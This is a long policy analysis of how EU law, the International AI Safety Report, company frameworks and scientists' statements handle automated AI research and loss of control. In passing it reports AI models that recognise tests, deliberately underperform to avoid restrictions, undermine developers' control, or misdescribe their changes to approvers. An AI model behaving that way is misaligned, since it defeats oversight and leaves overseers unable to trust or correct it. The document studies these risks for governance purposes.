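Whether automated research is essential to a product depends on how one reads "essential". The example laboratory has revenue above $500 million, so it presumably sells a product, which its research model may help to build. On a strict reading, the model isn't essential, because the company could make the same product more slowly with human researchers. On a looser reading, the model is essential to how the company actually makes the product, particularly if no human team could now replace the agents on schedule. The looser reading becomes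 more natural as AI takes over more of the work.

If the laboratory also used its model to screen job applicants for an office in Dublin, it would meet the condition about affecting the rights of people in the EU. The model would then count as being on the market, and the laboratory would have to assess all the model's systemic risks. Oddly, a second laboratory that used an identical model only to build a more powerful successor might have no such duty.

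Companies might also invoke the Act's exceptions for research. The Act excludes models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. It also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory that keeps a model purely to do AI research could claim that both exceptions apply. But a general-purpose model would not meet the "sole purpose" condition if the company also used it for other work, such as drafting contracts. It is also unclear whether research aimed at a better commercial product counts as "scientific" under the Act.

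Pistillo examines arguments that would bring much more internal use under the Act. Several concern AI systems, which are models together with the software and tools that make them usable. The Act covers systems that a company supplies for its own use in the EU, systems whose users are there, and foreign systems whose output people use there. An American laboratory might come under the Act if engineers in its Paris office used its research agents, or perhaps if it only sent them the results.

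Covering the system alone would achieve little, because the duties to assess systemic risk apply to models. An agent that writes training code also doesn't obviously belong to any high-risk category for systems. Pistillo therefore relies on another sentence of recital 97, which treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. A research model almost always needs such a system to run code and use tools. On this argument, the laboratory placed its model on the market when it gave it to its own researchers.

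The argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of Recital 97, which says the duties should "in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. If using a model in an internal system always counted as placing it on the market, this exception would cover very little. Apollo Research, in its summary of the memorandum, acknowledges remaining uncertainty about internal general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

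Even if the Act covers the laboratory's model, several duties were written for product launches. The company completes its full assessment before placing the model on the market and sends the Model Report by then. Six-monthly updates apply to its most capable models "available on the market", and outside researchers get access to versions on the market. If internal use counts as market placement, the report is due by the time that use begins. Otherwise, the AI Office may not receive a Model Report.

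The code requires a Model Report, or at least an interim version, before an ordinary public release. ALLAI's complaint that the code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment is therefore wrong for those releases, but it may well be right for deployment inside a company. ALLAI also warns that dangers from internal models can spread outside the company through leaks, insider misuse and poor safety procedures.

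If the laboratory has signed the code and sells another model with systemic risk, the AI Office gets indirect information about its internal research. The laboratory's safety framework must take into account the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. The laboratory must also review the framework if a change in how it develops models could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. When it sells the successor that its research model helped to build, the successor's Model Report must explain how the laboratory developed it. By then the automated research is over, and if research runs at double speed, the laboratory may already be well into work on the next model.

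### Research automation in companies' own frameworks

Several large developers go further than the code's list. Pistillo collects the thresholds that three companies set for research automation in the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks:

- OpenAI tracked a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including by increasing its own capability.
- Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and a higher one for a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling.
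- Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and another for a model that could fully automate any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities, at a comparable cost.

These companies gave research automation its own thresholds, which weakens the argument that developers have no way to assess it. The thresholds measure different things, though. The example laboratory's doubling of progress plausibly crosses Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, if its model caused the doubling. The model would fall short of Anthropic's threshold for full automation of an entry-level job, because people still supervise and correct the work it leads.

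In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the public report that accompanied the model, Anthropic concluded that the model could not fully automate an entry-level research role. It added that models with very effective supporting software "may not be very far away" from that threshold. Reporting only whether the model had crossed the threshold would have left out this second, more useful finding.

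Such thresholds remain the company's choice. The AI Office receives each version of a signatory's framework unredacted, with a log of what changed and why, so it would notice if a company removed its threshold for research automation. But the company could defend the change under the code by arguing that loss of control already covers research automation. The public might learn less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

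### Signatories and enforcement

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so a company about the size of the example laboratory would face a maximum fine of roughly €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

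The AI Office's power to demand information could partly make up for what Model Reports leave out. If the Act covers a model, the Office could ask what share of research the model leads or how much progress has accelerated. But the Office has to think to ask, whereas if automated AI research were a listed risk, the company would have to assess and report on it unprompted.

According to ALLAI, the signatories shortly after the duties took effect in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that covers research automation. Meta declined to sign, citing concerns about innovation in Europe.

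Meta, which refused to sign the code, must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act and show the AI Office that its methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code's. The European Commission warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. With signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine because of those commitments. A company outside the code isn't bound by its four specified risks, so it could in principle give research automation more or less attention than a signatory does.

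Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. The European Commission counts later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model. This broad definition helps to bring internal versions under the Act, but the Commission accepts that it also allows the delay to cover a release that a company markets as new. A laboratory could therefore use automated research to improve an old model considerably and still have until August 2027 to comply for that model.

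The list of risks can also change. The European Commission plans to consider updating the code at least every two years, which would mean by about the middle of 2027, in response to new technology or changes in the risks. It will also consider a faster update, with the signatories' agreement, if there is an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm. That condition suits a sudden emergency better than a gradual acceleration of research, during which the threat may never look imminent.

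## The International AI Safety Report: a matter of pace and of control

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI for governments and imposes no duties. The second edition, from February 2026, does not list research automation as a separate risk. The report discusses it mostly in a section on how quickly AI might improve, as one reason progress could speed up, and mentions it briefly under loss of control.

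### Authorship and standing

Governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England started the International AI Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025, followed by two shorter Key Updates in October and November and a second edition in 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. Over 100 experts contributed, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat.

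More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the United Nations, nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries doesn't include the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to include in the report. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented on drafts. None of this commits a government to the report's contents, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of its backers.

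The International AI Safety Report explains the trade-offs policymakers face but makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. On loss of control, for example, it notes that keeping AI out of critical systems would sacrifice some of the technology's benefits, but allowing it in may increase the risk if safeguards fail.

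### The three risk groups

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about:

- Malicious use covers people who deliberately do harm with AI, through scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. The two entries are unreliability and loss of control.
- Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The entries are effects on labour markets and on human autonomy.

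A company that automates its research carefully doesn't fit any of these groups. Nobody is misusing the model, the model does what its developers want, and a single company's internal use isn't widespread. Faster research could bring forward the harms in all three groups, but a classification by cause has no obvious place for something that mainly changes when harms occur.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that its groups overlap and leave things out. Its glossary also defines "risk factors", a term that would suit research automation, as conditions that can make harm more likely or more severe. The example it gives is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for criminals to obtain and misuse an AI system. Hugging Face used much the same term when it objected to the EU code's original entry.

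### Research automation as a question of pace

In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030. It could slow down or stall, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They don't say in the summary how likely such an acceleration is. In their review of current capabilities, they state more firmly that researchers increasingly use AI to accelerate AI research, and refer readers to section 1.3, on capabilities by 2030, for the implications.

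Most of the evidence is in that section, under a heading that describes the size of the effect as "unclear". The main forecast comes from a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields, gave 8%.

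The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the specialists started above 18%. It more than doubled, which suggests that the superforecasters thought research ability mattered a great deal. But even under this assumption, they did not expect progress to triple in speed. The study asked about the pace of progress in general, so the figures also cover speedups from other causes, such as a surge in computing power.

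Test results were mixed too. On a benchmark of research engineering, AI agents did better than people at two-hour tasks but succeeded less often at eight-hour ones. Bengio and colleagues caution that such tests leave out real obstacles, including ambiguous goals and the long time it can take to find out whether a new algorithm improved a model. Better agents would not necessarily remove this delay. If a test model takes three weeks to train, the laboratory waits three weeks for the answer, however quickly its agents wrote the code.

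The International AI Safety Report says that "decades of progress could happen in years" if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier. This feedback loop is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Later in the same section, the report lists the loop as a gap in the evidence, with "minimal empirical understanding" of how it works. It also says that it is unclear how much human oversight automated research will need.

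Section 1.3 also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. In the fourth, AI matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks, partly because AI coding assistants contribute more and more to building AI. The historical comparison for this scenario is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived.

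The third scenario could turn into the fourth after a few years. In the third, progress merely continues, but AI can still do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate of a great acceleration under a similar condition. However, AI that can complete many month-long tasks wouldn't necessarily outperform researchers.

### Research automation and loss of control

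Section 2.2.2 covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If staff at a laboratory lost track of their agents' experiments for a week but could still shut everything down, that would presumably not qualify.

According to the International AI Safety Report, loss of control would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. Research automation comes up twice in the discussion.

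The International AI Safety Report first mentions automated AI research when it describes how competition, and the hope of a lasting advantage from moving early, will shape companies' deployment of AI in sensitive places "such as critical infrastructure or AI research and development itself". Companies under this pressure may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. The glossary goes further by listing AI development as an example of a "critical sector", where failures or misuse pose especially serious risks to the public, alongside government decision-making and critical infrastructure. A government that took this strong statement literally might supervise research agents as closely as software that runs a power grid.

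The second mention is in a summary of changes since January 2025. The International AI Safety Report describes progress in capabilities for automating AI research, which it says "can accelerate loss of control scenarios", and refers readers back to section 1.3. But that section is about speed and doesn't explain how automated research would lead to loss of control. Clymer and colleagues' account, in which people understand and check less of the work as agents do more of it, would have supplied that explanation.

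The report's table of capabilities relevant to loss of control also omits research ability. Its seven entries include deception, evading oversight and autonomous replication. The report describes the table as non-exhaustive, and the entry for "agentic capabilities" covers the planning and tool use that a research agent needs. But the EU code explicitly lists the capability to automate AI research.

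The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control becomes nominal. Section 2.2.2 covers only the active kind. Engineers in an automated laboratory who approve thousands of changes without reading them would be closer to the passive kind, which the report partly discusses under human autonomy, a systemic risk. The report's full view of research automation is therefore spread across a forecast and the sections on malfunctions and systemic risks.

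### Company frameworks

In the risk management chapter, Bengio and colleagues compare the risks that 12 companies' safety frameworks cover. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and the smaller developer Magic have separate entries for automated AI research. Microsoft includes it under advanced autonomy. The other six, including Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, don't list it.

An even split is weak evidence of a consensus, and the chapter only describes what companies do. The International AI Safety Report doesn't address whether research automation should also appear in its own list of risks, and it stresses that evidence on whether these frameworks work is limited.

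### The Key Updates and newer evidence

Research automation was less prominent in the two updates of 2025. The first, *International AI Safety Report, First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025), mentions AI research when explaining why mathematical reasoning matters, since it also helps with "contributing to AI research itself". It calls AI systems useful research assistants but "not yet autonomous scientists", and describes an automated research system whose papers had shallow literature reviews and occasionally contained invented results. Its section on monitoring and controlling AI covers models that recognise tests and change their behaviour, but doesn't mention research automation.

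In the November update on safeguards, *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) already count 12 companies with safety frameworks. They summarise the main concerns as weapons, cyber capabilities and "autonomous behaviour". This summary does not show the entries on AI research that appear in the February table.

By February, research automation had its own subheading in the forecasts, two mentions under loss of control and a place in the table of company frameworks. It had become more visible but was still not a risk category. Comparison with the updates is a little unfair, because they were short and deliberately selective.

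The full report's scope also narrowed between editions. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the second concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Research automation should fit this scope well, so a lack of space is a less convincing explanation for its absence from the risk chapter.

The second edition uses evidence from before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 AI could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person two and a half hours. They expected this task length to double roughly every seven months, which would have meant about five hours by the spring of 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave an estimate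 of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because METR had updated its set of tasks and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

A forecast about mathematics became outdated even sooner. The experts in the February edition gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

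The gap in evidence about research automation has also narrowed. OpenAI's figures for research tasks and METR's study of Anthropic provide the kind of measurements that the International AI Safety Report lacked, although both depend heavily on access and data that the companies control. The report said that behaviours relevant to loss of control had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratory settings and that models didn't consistently show them in deployment. OpenAI's six disclosures of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026 don't amount to loss of control in the report's sense, but they make that assessment look dated.

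The argument about bottlenecks has held up better. The fact that models complete longer tasks and score higher doesn't show that large experiments take less time, or that each generation of models speeds up development of the next by more than the previous generation did.

### The consequences of treating it as a forecast

The second edition's entries on risks explain how the harm could happen, assess the evidence and discuss mitigations. Research automation gets only part of this treatment because it appears in Section 1.3, which is about capabilities.

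| | Loss of control | Research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Disputed; the writers judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities | 8% or 20% for a tripling of the pace of progress, from any cause |
| Severity | Up to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, in some experts' view | An estimate of speed, with no estimate of harm |
| How it could happen | Capabilities, harmful tendencies and an environment that gives the opportunity | A feedback loop that bottlenecks may slow |
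| Mitigations | Monitoring, better alignment methods, safety cases and others | None specific to it |
| Problem for policymakers | Whether to limit AI systems' access and permissions | How to plan for several possible rates of progress |

There is a reasonable case for this treatment. The speed of progress affects every risk in the report, so it makes sense to discuss it once, before the individual risks. A separate entry could also count the same harms twice, since a cyberattack that comes a year early would already be counted as a cyberattack. And at the end of 2025 there was little evidence from which to estimate severity.

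The drawback of this approach is that it leaves out how acceleration would affect the other risks. The International AI Safety Report describes in one section how progress might triple in speed and in another how safeguards against biological weapons are imperfect, but it does not calculate how much less time there would be to improve those safeguards.

Forecasts also lead to different advice about what to monitor. Bengio and colleagues suggest watching evaluations on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of capability. These are sensible indicators of speed, but they would not show how much of a company's research is led by AI, or whether the staff still understand that research.

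The section has one practical warning for regulators, many of whom use the amount of computing used to train a model to decide which developers to supervise. The International AI Safety Report estimates that better algorithms could let developers match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing by 2030. A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train might then take 10^24 or 10^25, and fall below a threshold it would exceed today. The report ties this range to the upper end of current estimates of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, but that rate would compound to about 1,300 times over four years. The range fits the middle estimate of threefold a year much better. If research automation speeds up algorithmic progress, fixed thresholds will become outdated even sooner.

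### Influence on regulation

The report has influenced law indirectly. The second draft of the EU code listed the report's 2024 interim version among the frameworks used to check whether a risk had enough international recognition. The European Commission could use later editions in the same way when it next reviews the code. Bengio helped write the code's safety chapter while chairing the report, so it is hard to treat the report as a wholly independent check on the code.

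If someone repeated the drafters' check with the second edition, the result for research automation would depend on what counts as recognition. The executive summary mentions research automation, the glossary calls AI development a critical sector, and half of the company frameworks cover it. But it has no entry in the risk chapter, so a drafter who looked only at the headings would conclude that the report doesn't recognise it.

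The International AI Safety Report advises against using its list of risks as a test of importance. It states that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean the risk is likely, severe or in need of a policy response, and that the chapter isn't an exhaustive survey. The second edition leaves out bias and privacy partly to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. A drafter who judged importance by the headings would therefore underrate those risks for a reason unrelated to their severity.

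### The report and the example laboratory

The report places no duties on the example laboratory, but a regulator could still use it to decide what to ask the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues count a company's use of its own system as deployment, so their account of deployment environments applies even though the model is only used internally. That account covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it is permitted to do. The laboratory's agents presumably run code and use large computing clusters, in a sector that the glossary calls critical. A regulator would have good reason to ask what the agents can do without a person's approval, and whether they can change the tools that monitor them.

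The report would also make a regulator cautious about the laboratory's clean record. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and in experiments some have deliberately scored lower when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Seeing no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if the record comes mainly from tests.

The forecasts are less helpful for judging the laboratory's doubled speed. At twice the old rate, six years of progress takes three years, not the two specified in the pilot study. That study concerned AI progress in general, and one company could double its pace while the rest of the field did not advance. A regulator couldn't use the 8% or the 20% as the probability that this laboratory will cause harm, or even that it will keep accelerating.

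A regulator also could not learn from the report whether it is worrying for AI to lead a quarter of research, at what share human approval stops meaning much, or whether a doubling calls for any response. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about the systems companies use internally. The laboratory has most of the relevant evidence, and the regulator would need another legal basis to demand it.

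## Scientists' consensus statements: red lines, research priorities and calls to slow down

Groups of scientists have also issued joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. Like the International AI Safety Report, these statements impose no duties, but they do make recommendations. In 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed banning AI systems that can improve themselves without human help. By the summer of 2026, the statements described research automation mainly as something companies already do, which governments should learn to measure and might one day need to slow down.

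### The Beijing red line

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI scientists, mostly from China and the West. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

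About two dozen people signed it, including Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance also signed. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is listed as a signatory, although those companies would have been among the first to face the proposed rules.

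The signatories proposed five red lines. Four concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and systems that consistently mislead people about whether they might cross the other lines. The remaining line, on "autonomous replication or improvement", is that no AI system may be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

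Research automation therefore shares an entry with self-copying. The pairing makes sense, because both could increase the number or power of AI systems without anyone deciding that they should. A red line at self-improvement would take effect earlier than one at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. By the time AI reached the later line, people might no longer be able to enforce it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a separate appeal, cites experts who expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult within years.

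IDAIS also asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met global standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The signatories wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

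### The wording as a rule

Scientists wrote the Beijing statement as a proposal, not a statute. Reading it as a statute is still useful, because a government that adopted the red line would have to decide what each phrase means.

The phrase "improve itself" clearly covers building a successor, so a system can cross the line without altering its own code. A model that trains a small spam filter doesn't cross it, because the filter's abilities aren't similar to the model's own. An agent that rewrites its own instructions, or the software around it, is a harder case, because it may perform better afterwards although the underlying model is unchanged. The signatories set no minimum size for an improvement, and trivial forms of this, such as an agent keeping notes on its past mistakes, are ordinary product features.

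The words "able to" make this red line a ban on an ability, whereas the line on power seeking bans actions. If "able" refers only to skill, a model good enough to build its successor crosses the line however closely people watch it. If it also requires opportunity, a company can comply by denying the model the passwords and computing power it would need. The organisers' summary supports the stricter interpretation, since it describes a ban on *developing* systems that can autonomously improve. But the words "without explicit human approval" fit the looser one better, because withholding approval doesn't remove a model's skill.

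Requiring "explicit" approval rules out silent tolerance, but a manager could perhaps still approve a month of experiments in advance. Requiring assistance as well makes the rule much stricter. If a company's board formally authorised an agent to design, train and test a successor by itself, the agent would have approval but no assistance, so it would cross the line. The rule would therefore prohibit fully automated AI research even when everyone involved had consented to it. If supplying chips and electricity counted as assistance, the requirement would mean nothing, because every AI system needs them.

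Ordinary AI-assisted coding doesn't cross the red line. A programmer who asks for a function, reads it, tests it and adds it to the training code has both approved the change and helped make it. The case is less clear for an agent that edits training code overnight and launches new runs under a standing instruction. Someone approved that work in a general sense, but it is hard to say who assisted. Most companies that automate research will eventually move from the first arrangement towards the second, and the red line's wording doesn't specify when they should stop.

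The example laboratory's research practices comply. A person supervises, corrects and approves all AI-led work, which counts as both approval and assistance as long as the approval is more than a formality. The laboratory's doubled rate of progress is irrelevant, because even a laboratory going ten times as fast would not cross the line if people took a real part in every step.

It is less clear whether the laboratory's model complies. Since the burden of proof is on the developer, the laboratory would have to show that the model couldn't build a comparable system alone. It could test this by giving an agent a research project in an isolated environment, with no supervisor, and recording how far the agent got. The laboratory's clean record wouldn't settle the matter, because it only shows how the model behaves when people correct its work.

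Keeping the model inside the company wouldn't exempt it from the proposed rules either. The signatories wanted rules for systems that companies develop as well as those they deploy, and their registration scheme applies to training runs. The proposal is much clearer than EU law on this point. The statement gives no number for the registration threshold, but a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably exceed any plausible one.

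### Venice and Shanghai

The statement from the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting. Under the statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an international body could set standards for checking this, and countries could enforce them by restricting access to their markets. The signatories now included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of a European standards committee on AI.

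This is more practical than the Beijing statement because it assigns particular officials to judge a developer's evidence. The example laboratory would have to persuade a national authority that its model was safe, and could no longer rely on its own opinion. But the authority would still have to decide what "improve itself" means.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception. Hinton, Yao, Bengio and the other signatories warned that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" supported by an international body, and systems that are safe by design. IDAIS' summary of the statement doesn't mention research automation, but the warning directly affects the Beijing rule, because an engineer can't meaningfully approve a change to the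 training code if the agent that wrote it has misdescribed what the change does.

### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists what scientists need to find out and leaves policy to others. It drew on a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, and the EU's AI Office. All took part as individuals, so their employers did not necessarily agree with the result.

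In the chapter on risk assessment, Song and colleagues put "AI research and development" in two lists. The first covers potentially dangerous capabilities that evaluators should test, and also includes cyber skills and psychological manipulation. The second covers capabilities that could help a system undermine human control, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computing power. Both lists describe what a model can do, much like the EU code's list of sources of risk. For each capability, the contributors also wanted research into how often and why systems use it against their developers' wishes.

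*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, came out in July after a May meeting with participants from 13 countries. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. AI research is still in both lists, but the new edition also discusses how companies use AI in their own research. Its chapter on societal resilience includes pervasive internal use of AI among the important developments since the first meeting.

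Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that internal use of AI might in future accelerate progress beyond what society can manage. They also write that companies using AI to oversee AI already find it harder to understand whether their own safety checks work. The same entry covers both speed and oversight, two concerns that the EU's drafters struggled to fit under one heading.

Neither edition gives research automation its own numbered section. The 2026 edition discusses it in detail under monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, next to topics such as tracing AI-generated images. A summary for policymakers combines it with loss of control in a single area called "Loss of control and oversight of automated frontier AI development". Someone who read only the summary would take research automation for a problem of control and miss the resilience chapter's point that it might also be a problem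 of pace.

The change from capability to use matters more than the headings. The second Singapore edition again distinguishes a company that automates its research from one that only could, a distinction lost in the EU drafts. Its contributors want measurements of how research spending divides between labour and capital, how companies divide research effort between people and AI, how often AI subverts the work, and whether automated safety research keeps pace with automated capabilities research.

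The example laboratory could answer some of these questions immediately. AI leads a quarter of its research, and the laboratory knows of no subversion. But it would need to do new work to find out whether its safety research has sped up as much as its capabilities research. If both have doubled in speed, the laboratory has less time to prepare for each new danger but is also preparing faster. If only capabilities research has, its safeguards are falling behind. The laboratory can't tell which is happening from AI's share of its research or the lack of known subversion.

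Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also suggest secure technical infrastructure that would let outside authorities learn about internal uses of AI above regulatory thresholds, but they don't propose requiring companies to install it. For now, a laboratory could agree with the whole document without changing anything it does.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

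The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text of an open letter by frontier lab employees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter is mainly about research automation. The signatories write that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research". They see a real risk that capabilities will then advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and policy tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

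*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a request for tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, rather than for a slowdown itself. By contrast, a Future of Life Institute statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It attracted more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

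The letter's signatories explain that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two companies might both prefer that each spend six extra months on safety. But if only one waits, it loses customers and staff to the other, so if neither trusts the other to wait, both carry on. An agreement helps only if each can check that the other is keeping it, and the signatories want governments to help make those checks possible.

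The letter is unusual among these statements because OpenAI and Anthropic, the organisations it concerns most directly, endorsed it and agreed with its central worry. But endorsing it required little of them, because it doesn't commit any company to a speed limit, a measurement or a date.

The letter also has narrower support than its list of famous names suggests. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's, and 2% of those at Google and Google DeepMind. The staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was presumably higher. The letter is good evidence that many senior people worry about automated research, but it provides little evidence about what most of their colleagues think.

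Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, approved of the passage on automated research but thought the letter understated the danger. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, and that ordinary security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, since it allowed people who disagree about the size of the danger to support the same preparations. That is a good argument for vague wording in a petition but would be a poor one in a law, because officials would have to know which danger they were preparing for.

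The example laboratory would not have to do anything immediately. If governments later built the tools and decided to use them, its doubled speed, which doesn't count under the Beijing rule, would become the most important fact about it.

In September 2026, Pachocki and Clark co-wrote a paper with Hinton and Bengio on an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities grow extremely quickly as AI improves AI. Two months earlier, the second Singapore edition had listed the plausibility and timing of such an explosion as a research question.

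### What a government can do with each statement

| | Red line | Research priority | Request to pace development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Beijing 2024 | Singapore 2025 and 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Question to answer | Has this system crossed the line? | What do we need to know? | How fast should progress be? |
| A government's first step | Define the line in law and appoint someone to judge cases | Fund the research and get data from companies | Start talks with other countries and develop ways to check compliance |
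| Effect on the example laboratory | It must show that its model can't build a comparable one alone | Researchers may ask for its figures | None yet, but it may later have to slow down |

Red lines are the only classification in this group that requires a developer to stop. A court can enforce a prohibition without deciding how likely the harm is, which is useful here because experts disagree so much about the likelihood. The disadvantage is that a red line works only if it is set at the right level. If it is too low, it prohibits ordinary programming tools, and if it is too high, a company reaches it only after people have lost the ability to intervene.

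A government can act on a research priority much sooner because it doesn't need to settle that definition first. It can fund better measurements while companies carry on as before. Those measurements would not protect anyone directly, but without them officials would struggle to enforce a red line or a slowdown.

Pacing requires the most cooperation. One country could ban its companies from letting AI systems improve themselves unaided, but if it slowed only those companies, foreign companies might overtake them. It would also have to choose how to measure progress. Limits on computing power are comparatively easy to check, but they would not slow a laboratory whose agents found better algorithms for the chips it already had.

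### Vagueness and verification

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows what the Beijing red line prohibits. The signatories anticipated this, and the vagueness was supposed to be temporary. IDAIS called for methods to make the red lines precise before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

More than two years later, scientists still had not drawn a clear line. The second Singapore edition calls for research to develop "operationalized" red lines, precise enough to test, in connection with an intelligence explosion. It also describes AI as already in use throughout companies, including to develop new models. A clear line may still be possible, but companies automated much of their research before scientists had worked out where it was.

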